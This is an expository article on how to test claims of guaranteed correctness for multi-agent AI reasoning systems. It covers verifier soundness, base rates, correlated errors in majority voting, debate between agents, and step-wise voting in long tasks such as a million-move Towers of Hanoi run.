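# Verifying claims of guaranteed correctness for multi-agent AI reasoning systems

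## What a guarantee of correctness says

A language model is a program that continues a text one fragment at a time, drawing each fragment from a probability distribution it computes from the text so far. An *agent* is a language model given its own instructions, and sometimes tools such as a calculator or a code interpreter, to do one part of a task. A *multi-agent system* combines, compares or checks the outputs of several agents to produce one answer. Developers build these systems partly to catch the mistakes that language models make. Some developers also offer a *guarantee*, a statement that if the listed assumptions hold, the answer is correct, either always or with at least a stated probability.

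Suppose a student asks a system that answers mathematics questions how many prime numbers there are up to 181. One agent, the solver, proposes 42, which is correct, but the student does not know that. The system can put the same question to four more agents and return the majority answer. It can pass the solver's answer and working to a *verifier*, meaning the agent, program or person that accepts or rejects a proposed solution. Or it can require a proof in a language that a machine can check.

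*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) starts from much the same position. In its example, a student named Bob asks an algebra question of a model that scores 90% on algebra benchmarks. The model answers 42, and Bob has to decide whether to believe it. The benchmark score is an average over other questions, so he can't use it to determine whether this particular answer is right. He could ask the model to explain its answer, but the explanation might be persuasive even if the answer is wrong, or unconvincing even if it is right.

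### The parts of a claim

Nobody can test a guarantee until its author has stated the class of tasks, the specification, the source of randomness, the error probability and the assumptions.

The class of tasks is the set of questions that the guarantee covers. One example, from Amit and colleagues, is "Count the primes up to any given whole number below a billion". "Mathematics" hardly qualifies as a class, because it includes unsolved conjectures and badly posed questions. If the guarantee is about average performance, the author also has to state how often each kind of question comes up.

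The specification is an exact statement of what counts as a correct answer. Even counting primes involves a choice about how close the answer must be. A user who needs only a rough count might accept any answer within some fixed distance of the true one, in which case 43 would count as correct. Other tasks have many correct answers, and some have none that everyone would agree on. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), whose guarantees concern a person questioning a model about its claim, deals with this by covering only statements with a decidable truth value.

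"Correct with probability 0.99" has a definite meaning only if we know the source of randomness, meaning what varies from one repetition to the next. The question may vary, if someone draws questions at random from a large set. The model's answer may vary, even when the question is the same. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to random sampling and limited numerical precision. The verifier's check may also vary. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organizer who reviews a conference schedule with J requirements by checking one of them, chosen uniformly at random. If the schedule violates any requirement, the check finds a violation with probability at least 1/J. Nothing the model writes can lower this bound, because it comes entirely from the organizer's random choice.

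The error probability needs a unit, such as errors per answer or per step. When each answer takes several thousand steps, one error in a thousand steps is a much weaker guarantee than one error in a thousand answers. The assumptions are the conditions that must hold for that probability to be valid. Guarantees based on voting usually assume *independent errors*, meaning that one agent's mistake does not change the probability that another agent errs on the same task. If the agents share a misconception about primes, the stated probability may be wrong even if it was calculated correctly.

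### Three strengths of guarantee

Write x for a question, F\*(x) for its correct answer and y for the answer that the system returns. The weakest kind of guarantee is an average over tasks:

Pr[y = F\*(x)] ≥ α, with x drawn at random from a stated distribution of questions.

Bob's 90% is a number of this kind. A system can reach 90% by answering nine tenths of the questions correctly every time and the remaining tenth wrongly every time. If Bob's question is in that tenth, he has no way to tell, and asking again will not help.

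A per-task guarantee removes the average over questions:

for every x in the class, Pr[y = F\*(x)] ≥ 1 − δ, where only the system's own randomness varies.

A guarantee that gives Bob a number for his own question is much harder to establish, because it has to hold for questions nobody has tried.

The strongest kind holds for every input even if the agents are adversarial, that is, even if they do whatever is most likely to get a wrong answer through. It is a property of the verifier, V, and its name is *soundness*. In the definition that Amit and colleagues use,

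for every question x, every wrong answer y and every possible prover, Pr[V accepts] ≤ s.

The prover is the party that tries to convince the verifier, and s is the soundness error. The definition allows the prover unlimited computing power and full knowledge of how the verifier works. This is useful even for a model that nobody suspects of malice, because a bound that holds for every prover also covers one that exploits the verifier's biases. Zhang and colleagues point out that language models acting as judges tend to favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them, and that a prover could exploit such biases.

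Soundness limits only what the verifier accepts. A verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound but useless, so the theory also requires *completeness*, which means that the verifier accepts correct solutions, always or with at least a stated probability. Amit and colleagues require that some honest prover exists who can always convince the verifier of the correct answer, but a particular language model may not be able to act as that prover. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models could, using 100 test cases in which the claim was true and a valid proof was attainable. The verifiers' soundness error was at most 2⁻²³, or about one in eight million. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 62 of the 100 cases on average over three runs, and one built on the smaller GPT-5.6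 Terra passed about 41. A user of such a system could therefore trust nearly any answer the verifier accepted, but would quite often not get an accepted answer.

These guarantees require a verifier that someone can analyse. Amit and colleagues have in mind a hand-written program, for which a person proves the bound s from the specification. No comparable proof is available when the verifier is a language model. *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that such a verifier may reject good arguments and miss flawed ones whenever it works near the limit of its competence. The paper therefore claims no formal soundness for its system and reports how well the system separates right answers from wrong ones.

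### From acceptance to correctness

Suppose the developer of the mathematics system reports that its verifier accepts only 5% of wrong solutions. This figure is the probability that the verifier accepts a solution given that the solution is wrong. The student wants to know the probability that a solution is wrong given that the verifier accepted it. These probabilities can differ, so the 5% figure does not imply that 95% of accepted solutions are correct.

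Three quantities connect the two. The *base rate*, π, is the share of proposed solutions that are correct before any check. The *true-accept rate*, c, is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct solution, and the *false-accept rate*, f, is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A proposed solution is both correct and accepted with probability πc, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − π)f. Together these make up all the accepted solutions, so the share of them that is correct is

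P(correct | accepted) = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f).

Doctors know this quantity as the positive predictive value of a test, with the prevalence of the disease in the place of π.

Suppose a verifier accepts correct solutions at a rate of c = 0.99 and wrong ones at a rate of f = 0.05. If one solution in ten is correct, then out of 1,000 proposals it accepts 99 of the 100 correct ones and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so about 69% of the accepted solutions are correct. If only one in a thousand is correct, the same verifier accepts 99 correct solutions and 4,995 wrong ones out of 100,000 proposals, and the share of accepted solutions that are correct falls to about 2%.

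| Base rate π | P(correct \| accepted), f = 0.05 | P(correct \| accepted), f = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

(c = 0.99 throughout.)

The same result is easier to reason with in odds. *Odds Law* (2026) states that acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by c/f. Here c/f is 19.8, so odds of 1 to 9 become 2.2 to 1. No single check can raise the odds by more than that factor, however the solver arrived at its proposal. The rule assumes that the verifier's error rates, on correct solutions and on wrong ones, do not depend on the solver. This matters when a developer measures c and f on one model's solutions and applies them to another's. If the second model's wrong answers are more plausible, the verifier will accept more of them, and f will be higher than the measured value.

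Many systems keep generating solutions until the verifier accepts one, but this does not get around the formula either. *When Does Verification Pay Off* (2025) explains that, with unlimited attempts, the accuracy of such a system approaches the share of accepted solutions that are correct. If the solver is right one time in a thousand on a question, the verifier above would accept a solution after about 20 attempts on average, and that solution would be wrong 98% of the time.

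A user seldom knows π, but anyone who runs the system can measure the share A of proposals that the verifier accepts. Since wrong solutions that get through make up at most f of all proposals, at most f/A of the accepted solutions are wrong. With π = 0.1, the verifier accepts 14.4% of proposals and the bound is 0.35, close to the true share of 0.31. With π = 0.001, it accepts 5.1% and the bound is 0.98. An acceptance rate barely above the false-accept rate is therefore a bad sign, and a user can notice this without knowing any correct answers. Amit and colleagues use similar reasoning to relate soundness to average accuracy. If a verifier with soundness error s accepts a share β of a model's answers, at least β − s of all the model's answers are correct.

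The rates in the worked example are generous by current standards. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs written by 19 language models to check agents' work. Depending on the model, these programs accepted between 21% and 70% of valid solutions and between about 4% and 21% of invalid ones. The best figures in the two ranges may come from different models, but even a verifier that combined them would have a ratio c/f of about 19. If one solution in ten is correct, the probability that an accepted solution is correct is again about 0.68, and the verifier would also reject three in ten correct solutions.

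### When a test finds no errors

Developers often support a claim of a low error rate by reporting that their system never failed in testing. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of trials. If the true error rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, the largest error rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication.

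So if the verifier in the example rejects all of 300 wrong solutions, its false-accept rate may still be as high as 1%. Only wrong solutions count towards n, because a false accept can't happen on a correct one. When the base rate is low, the remaining doubt is large. At π = 0.001, P(correct | accepted) is 100% if the false-accept rate is 0, but only 9% if it is 1%.

*The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a real case of this. A newborn, Casey, tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects perhaps one baby in 250,000. The test was new, and none of the 13,000 babies screened before Casey had tested positive. The probability that Casey had the disorder was 100% if the test's false-positive rate was zero, but only 1.7% if the rate was 3/13,000. Casey's father and his two co-authors narrowed this range by adding prior information about how often such tests go wrong,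 and arrived at 5.3%. Casey turned out to be healthy. The 5.3% figure depended on a prior judgement, and they showed that other reasonable priors changed it.

The rule also requires independent trials of the same kind as the cases the guarantee covers. Running one question three hundred times gives evidence about that question, while running three hundred randomly drawn questions once each gives evidence about an average across questions. Neither can establish an adversarial guarantee, because an adversary does not pick cases at random. That requires proving a bound from how the verifier works.

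### Three claims in circulation

Patel and colleagues claim a rate of 3.4 errors per million actions for a system in which up to 13 agents vote. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take nearly 900,000 trials without a failure. They derive it by assuming, among other things, that errors are independent. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, report completing one puzzle of more than a million steps without a mistake and give a formula for the probability of such a run. In July 2025 the company Harmonic claimed certainty in *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*. It said that its system, Aristotle, checks every solution with Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step, and so provides "a machine-checkable guarantee of correctness".

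Harmonic's chief executive, Tudor Achim, put it more bluntly in The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* (2025): "we actually do guarantee that there's no hallucinations". He limited this to the quantitative subjects that Aristotle supports, a loosely defined class of tasks. The specification is the statement of the problem in Lean. The company's technical report, *Aristotle* (2025), counts a problem as solved only if it has a complete Lean proof or, for geometry, a solution from a separate machine-checked system. By that standard, Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad. The report also acknowledges that the system makes errors when it translates intermediate steps into Lean. Those errors mostly waste effort, because the final theorem still needs a valid proof. An error in translating the question itself is more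 serious, because Lean would then certify a correct answer to a different question from the one the student asked.

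## Voting among agents and the assumption of independent errors

The student can ask several agents, rather than one, to count the primes up to 181 and take the answer that most of them give. The *jury theorem*, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, concerns a group that chooses between two answers, one of which is correct. Suppose every member is right with the same probability, above one half, and their errors are independent. Then a majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. If the members are right less than half the time, the majority's probability of being right approaches 0.

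The binomial formula gives the size of the effect. Let p be the probability that one agent errs and n the number of agents, an odd number so that no vote ties. Then

P(majority wrong) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n agents err. With p = 0.05 and five agents, the majority is wrong when three, four or five of them err. The sum is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵, or about 0.12%. With 13 agents at least seven have to err, and the probability falls to about one in a million. Each extra pair of agents divides the error by between five and six.

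When a question has more than two possible answers, the agents that are wrong may split their votes, so the correct answer can win without a majority. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a version of the theorem for this case. If all agents have the same probabilities of giving each answer, and the correct answer is the most likely, the probability that the vote is correct approaches one as agents are added. This holds even if each agent's chance of answering correctly is well below one half. The condition applies to each question separately. On a question where a wrong answer is the most likely, that answer will almost certainly win once there are enough voters.

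### The Six Sigma Agent

Patel and colleagues base their claim of 3.4 errors per million actions on the binomial formula. Their system, the Six Sigma Agent, is named after a manufacturing standard with the same error rate. It splits a business task, such as reconciling an invoice with a contract, into small actions and has five agents carry out each one. Software groups the answers that mean the same thing. If the largest group has at least 60% of the votes, a language model picks the best answer from that group. Otherwise the system adds agents, four at a time, up to a total of 13.

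The derivation makes three assumptions:

- Independence: agents err independently of one another.
- Bounded error: an agent errs less than half the time on any action within its capability.
- Error diversity: agents that err seldom give the same wrong answer. The probability that they all do is at most 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of possible answers.

Patel and colleagues argue that the agents' errors are independent because the agents run with different random seeds and at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how much a model's outputs vary). They also cite earlier work that sampled several lines of reasoning from one model as support for independence and error diversity. If an action breaks the bounded-error assumption, they advise splitting it further or giving it to a stronger model, but someone would first have to identify those actions. Error diversity adds no constraint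 when an action has only two possible outcomes, because the limit 1/(m − 1) is then 1.

The paper's evidence does not test these assumptions. It reports error rates for financial documents, support tickets and contracts, but gives no number of trials, and according to its appendix the rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula". The formula also does not produce the headline figure. At p = 0.05, the smallest odd number of agents that meets the target of 3.4 errors per million is 13, where the error rate is 1.0 per million.

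The rate of contested votes, which they do seem to have measured, fits the assumptions poorly. About 11% of actions had a contested vote, for which they give a three-to-two split as an example. Independent agents with a 5% error rate would produce a split at least that close on only 2.3% of actions. Ambiguous actions or software that fails to group equivalent answers could explain the excess, but either would depart from the model behind the formula.

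The 13-agent calculation also does not apply to a system that usually stops after five votes. If four of the first five agents give the same wrong answer, the system accepts it. If errors are independent, at least four of five agents err on about 30 actions in a million. When an action has only two possible outcomes, agents that err must give the same wrong answer, so these cases alone put the error rate well above 3.4 per million.

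Patel and colleagues do consider what happens when errors are not independent. They measure dependence by the correlation between two agents' errors,

ρ = (P(both err) − p²) / (p(1 − p)),

which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the two agents always err together. They report that sampling at temperature 0.7 lowered ρ from 0.42 to 0.18, and that using different model families brought it to about 0.08. Their bound on the error of the vote is then

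(1 − ρ) × (error under independence) + ρp.

The paper describes a system in which all agents share a single outcome with probability ρ and otherwise err independently. It concludes that the system can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but this is an algebra error, because the printed expression is one minus the tolerable correlation. Solving the bound correctly for 13 agents gives a tolerable correlation of about 0.00005. At the paper's reported correlation of 0.08, the bound is roughly 0.08 × 0.05, or 4,000 errors per million.

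### Tasks that are hard for every agent

The formula uses one error rate for all tasks. Suppose instead that each agent errs 80% of the time on 4% of tasks and 1.875% of the time on the rest. The average error rate is still 5%, since 0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.01875 = 0.05. Suppose also that all agents who err on a task give the same wrong answer. At least seven of 13 agents err with probability 99.3% on a hard task, but almost never on an easier one. The vote is therefore wrong on about 4% of all tasks, nearly 40,000 times as often as the formula predicts.

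| Number of agents | Vote error, every task at 5% | Vote error, 4% of tasks hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 3.8% |
| 13 | 0.0001% | 4.0% |

Beyond three agents, adding voters makes the result slightly worse, because a larger group is more certain to get the hard tasks wrong.

The agents in this example answer without influencing one another, so their errors are independent on any fixed task. But we usually don't know which tasks are hard, so one agent's mistake is evidence that the task is hard and raises the probability that a second agent errs from 5% to 52%. Different random seeds can make errors independent on a fixed task, but the calculation with a single p also needs independence across tasks, which no choice of seeds can provide.

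Condorcet's theorem still holds on each task separately, but on the hard ones, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. Patel and colleagues could reply that these tasks break the bounded-error assumption and so lie outside the guarantee, but the figure would still not hold. The assumption allows an error rate of 40% on 1% of tasks. Thirteen voters would then get those tasks wrong 23% of the time if the wrong agents agreed, adding about 2,300 errors per million tasks.

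Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a vote on their outputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran them on a million randomly generated inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

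Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation in 1985. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Two versions written independently both fail with probability

E[θ(x)²] = (E[θ(x)])² + Var(θ(x)).

The first term on the right is the probability that both programs fail if their errors are independent. The second is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so programs written by teams that never communicate will still fail together more often than they would under independence. In the example with hard tasks, two agents both err on 2.6% of tasks, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent.

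Dividing Var(θ(x)) by p(1 − p) gives the correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0.49 in the example. The effect on a group follows from a standard formula. If S is the share of n agents that err on a task, then

Var(S) = p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Adding agents shrinks only the term with n in it, so the variance never falls below ρp(1 − p). The *effective number of voters*,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

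is the number of independent agents whose share of errors would vary as much. It can't exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.49, 13 agents are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no number of agents is worth much more than two.

The correlation alone does not determine how often the majority is wrong. For an average error of p = 0.05 and a correlation of ρ = 0.49, the bound of Patel and colleagues is 2.5%, but the vote in the example, which has the same values, is wrong on 4.0% of tasks. Their formula is exact for one pattern of dependence, and under other patterns the majority's error rate can be higher.

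### How often agents share errors

How much this matters in practice depends on the real values of ρ. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 language models make yes-or-no judgements on 1,557 items about whether evidence supports a claim, a mathematical solution is correct, a program works or an answer is true. Each model judged every item four times, once at temperature 0 and three times at 0.7, for a total of 174,384 votes.

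Li and Hai treat each vote as the result of a hidden continuous score crossing a threshold, and they estimate the correlation between the scores. This latent correlation is larger than the correlation between the errors themselves, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.08 that Patel and colleagues report. Repeated samples from one model had a median latent correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and a majority vote over three such samples brought almost no improvement. Open-weight models from different families had lower correlations, but still averaged about 0.58 on correct items and 0.60 on incorrect ones.

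In the simplest version of their model, all agents have the same accuracy a and the same latent correlation ρ. As the number of agents grows, the error of the majority approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For agents that are right 95% of the time with a latent correlation of 0.6, this floor is about 1.7%. An unlimited number of voters would cut the error of a single agent to a third, while the binomial formula promises to remove it.

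Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured separately how errors correlate within a fixed question and across questions. They gave 15 open-weight models 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, and collected 2.51 million answers before any agents communicated. The agents averaged their estimates on a logarithmic scale instead of taking a majority vote, but the formula for the effective number still applies directly. Within a single question and run, the errors of agents on the same team were practically uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.010 and +0.032. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. With that correlation, the formula makes thirty agents equivalent to 1.10 independent ones.

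Averaging thirty answers reduced the error of a single agent by a median of 1.7%. If the answers to each question had scattered around the true value, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 in four of the models, the answers spread out more than four times as widely, but the team's error changed by only about 1%. They tested fairly small models with extended reasoning switched off, so the value of 0.906 may not carry over to stronger models or other kinds of task.

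*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on error diversity, the assumption that wrong agents seldom agree. It measures how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. For questions with four options, Patel and colleagues assume that two wrong agents agree at most one third of the time, which is also the rate that random choice among the wrong options would produce. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average rate was 60%. On a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

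Wrong answers coincided even more often in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and the group's average accuracy of about 75%, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is too strong. But the vote fell far short of the roughly 98% that 15 independent voters with that average accuracy would have reached.

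They also report that on 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right, and say that the group "knows" the answer even when the vote is wrong. But with four options per question, at least one of 15 agents guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time, so the figure is weak evidence for that claim.

The hardest questions in the benchmark suggest that agents can share errors because they lack the same information. Some questions referred to a document that the models had not received, and at least one depended on a court ruling issued after the models' training data ended. Sampling the same agent again can't supply the missing information, and neither can adding another agent that also lacks it.

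The pattern extends to coding. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) ran 30 agents, all built on two of Anthropic's Claude models, on 55 real software issues. More than half of the agents failed on 23 of the issues (42%), while the average agent failed on 36%. There was at least one issue that no agent solved. The researchers do not conclude that voting made things worse, because the difference could be due to chance and the agents were so alike.

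Errors in the answer key can make agents look more dependent than they are. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models it tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. All 37 chose the same option on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others. The paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test. Anyone testing for dependent errors therefore needs to check the questions that every agent gets wrong. In the estimation study, Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of the questions as possible errors in the key. Removing these questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%, so errors in the key do not explain most of it.

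### Mixing models and changing the threshold

Developers often respond to these findings by using models from different families. This reduces dependence, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.08 for mixed families but do not describe how they measured it. The open-weight families that Li and Hai tested remained strongly correlated. After accounting for the models' capability and the type of task, Li and Hai could not establish that two models from one family shared more errors on incorrect items than two from different families. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models from the same company or with the same architecture. They also found that more accurate models agree more on their errors, even when they come from different companies and have different architectures. If that trend continues, mixing families will bring less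 independence as models improve.

A mixed group also has to include weaker models. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 mixtures of two to five models. Combining the five models closest in accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with single-model teams, a greater reduction than larger single-model teams achieved. But this mixture was no better than a team made up only of its best model, and no mixture significantly beat a team of the most accurate model in the study.

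Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, choose the members of a group by how much new information each adds about the correct answer, given the models already in it. On three sets of questions, this worked better than choosing the most accurate models. They also find that, in a model where all agents have the same accuracy and every pair has the same latent correlation, even the best rule for combining votes has the same error floor that Li and Hai derive for majority voting. Reducing error below that floor requires better agents or information that the votes don't contain.

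Another response is to measure the dependence between errors and set the voting rule accordingly. A group that approves payments, for example, might require five approvals out of seven if approving a bad payment is costly. Li and Hai used half of their items to estimate each model's error rates and the correlations between models, then used these estimates to choose how many approvals to require on the other half. They scored each rule by its loss, the rate of rejecting correct items plus a weighted rate of accepting incorrect ones. With losses multiplied by 100, majority voting averaged 60.25. Choosing the threshold based on the relative weight of the two mistakes, while still assuming independent errors, lowered the average to 52.50. Including the measured correlations lowered it to 50.77.

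Most of the gain therefore came from taking the costs into account, which requires no information about dependence. But the model with correlations predicted the loss on unseen items much better than the one that assumed independence (R² of 0.967 against 0.840), and this result is more useful for checking a guarantee. It means a developer can forecast a group's error rate fairly accurately from measured dependence. However, the unseen items came from the same four sets as the items used for the estimates, so a forecast for a new kind of task would need new measurements.

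### Discussion between agents

Agents can also read one another's answers and revise their own before they vote. Choi and colleagues compared this kind of debate with plain voting on seven benchmarks, using five copies of a small model. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for a single agent, 73.8% for the best form of debate and 76.9% for a vote without debate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Debate still did better than voting on some individual benchmarks.

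Choi and colleagues explain this with a model of how agents change their minds. Each agent holds a weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight. After each round, the agent adds one to the weight of an answer for every agent it saw give that answer, itself included. Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, so that each is right with probability 60%. On average, three give the correct answer and two give the wrong one. The new weights then average 6 and 4, so the probability of being right is still 60% on average. In this model, each agent's belief in the correct answer is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, so debate changes individual beliefs but does not make them more accurate on average.

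The result depends on the strong assumption that agents count answers and ignore the reasons given for them. The usual case for debate is that a correct argument is more persuasive than an incorrect one. If real agents could reliably recognise the better argument, their beliefs would drift towards the truth. Choi and colleagues report that debate does improve when they change the procedure to give correct responses more influence. The theorem therefore can't establish whether debate works, and the evidence on that question comes mostly from the experiments.

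Discussion can also make the vote less accurate by making the agents more alike. On arithmetic problems, five Qwen agents that voted without discussion were right 99% of the time. After three rounds in which every agent saw all the others' answers, their vote was right only 67% of the time. A single agent was right 81% of the time, which suggests that discussion also made the individual agents worse, an effect the martingale model does not predict.

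In the estimation study, three rounds of discussion in teams of five cut the spread of the answers by 93% but left the agents' shared error almost unchanged. Agents that revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's made the same small improvement but did not converge. A software fault showed some agents the wrong numbers for their peers' answers, but excluding the affected teams of identical models made little difference. Agreement among five agents after a discussion therefore deserves much less weight than agreement reached before they read each other's answers.

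A system can also compare the agents' arguments instead of counting votes. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) arrange the agents' reasoning as a tree, find the points where it diverges and have another language model judge which branch is better supported. Across four multi-agent systems built on small models, this method was on average about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. When the majority was wrong and a minority was right, it recovered the correct answer in 65% of cases on a set of school mathematics problems and in 82% on a set of competition problems. Any guarantee for such a system would have to depend on the judging model's error rates, since the number of agents on each side no longer decides the answer.

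### Agreement protocols

In distributed computing, a *Byzantine agreement* protocol lets a network of computers settle on one value even if some of them send false or contradictory messages. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease showed in 1982 that a network needs at least 3f + 1 computers to tolerate f faulty ones. The protocol guarantees that all honest computers settle on the same value, and that if they all start with the same value, they keep it.

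Neither condition requires the value to be true. If every honest agent starts out believing that there are 43 primes up to 181, a protocol that works perfectly must return 43, although the correct count is 42. Agreement is often enough in a database, where the copies only need to settle on the same order for some transactions and any order will do, but it does not change the number of primes.

Patel and colleagues compare their system with these protocols and argue that 2f + 1 agents are enough to tolerate f faults. They reason that language models are not adversarial, so a wrong answer resembles a *crash fault*, in which a computer stops working. But an agent with a wrong answer still votes, unlike a crashed computer. If at most f of the 2f + 1 agents are wrong, the majority is right, which follows from counting alone and needs no protocol. With 13 agents, the guarantee requires that at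 most six err on the same task, but in the example with hard tasks, seven or more err on 99.3% of the hard ones.

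## Splitting a task into steps and correcting each one

Voting on final answers works badly when a task takes many steps, because nearly every agent makes a mistake somewhere, and agents that go wrong in different places rarely reach the same answer. Some developers therefore split the task into small steps and have the agents vote on each one.

Even a small error rate makes a long task likely to fail, because every step must be correct. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its probability of completing s steps without a mistake is pˢ. For p = 0.99, this is 37% over 100 steps and about 0.004% over 1,000. An agent with an error rate of 0.2% would do very well on most benchmarks, but on average it would make its first mistake after about 500 steps. To have a 95% chance of completing a million steps, an agent working alone would need an error rate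 of about one in 20 million.

### Voting until one answer leads by k

Meyerson and colleagues built a system called MAKER that corrects errors at every step. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests they cite, language models working alone usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more disks.

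MAKER calls a new agent for every move. The agent receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The system discards any response that is too long or has the wrong format, and counts the others as votes. It collects votes on the same move until one answer leads every other by k votes. The next agent then receives the winning move and position, but no earlier history.

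Suppose that only two answers compete at a step, the correct one with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1 − p. If the correct answer wins after w wrong votes, it has received w + k votes, and any particular sequence of such votes has probability pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Swapping every vote in the sequence gives one in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏpʷ. The first probability is always (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times the second, so these are also the odds that the correct answer wins the vote. Therefore

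P(step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If p is the same at all s steps, the probability of completing the whole task without an error is

P(task correct) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

With p = 0.998, each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds that a step is correct by 499. At k = 3, those odds are about 124 million to one, and the probability of getting all 1,048,575 steps right is 99.2%. At k = 2, that probability would be 1.5%.

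Solving the second formula for k gives the smallest lead that reaches a target probability t:

k = ⌈ln(t⁻¹ᐟˢ − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This grows with the logarithm of s. At p = 0.998 and t = 0.95, a million steps need a lead of three, a billion need four and a trillion need five. Even if agents erred on one step in ten, a lead of eight would be enough for the puzzle with 20 disks.

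The steps have to be small for the voting to work. An agent that performs m steps in one call gets all of them right with probability pᵐ, and MAKER counts votes as equal only if they match exactly. For a fixed k, Meyerson and colleagues find that the expected cost per step is proportional to 1/pᵐ⁻¹. At p = 0.998, giving each agent 1,000 steps would cost about seven times as much as giving it one. Giving it 10,000 would cost about 500 million times as much, because a correct vote would almost never occur.

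### The run with 20 disks

To choose a model, they measured error rates on randomly selected steps and calculated what a 95% chance of success would cost with each one. Among the commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini was by far the cheapest on this measure, although GPT-4.1 nano cost less per word and o3-mini made fewer errors. The formula gave k = 3. For each step, the system requested at least three responses, the first at temperature 0 and the rest at 0.1. It discarded any response longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

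MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most steps needed only the first three votes, and after that the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as the theory predicts. The result would have been the same if each step had used the first answer to get three votes, regardless of its lead.

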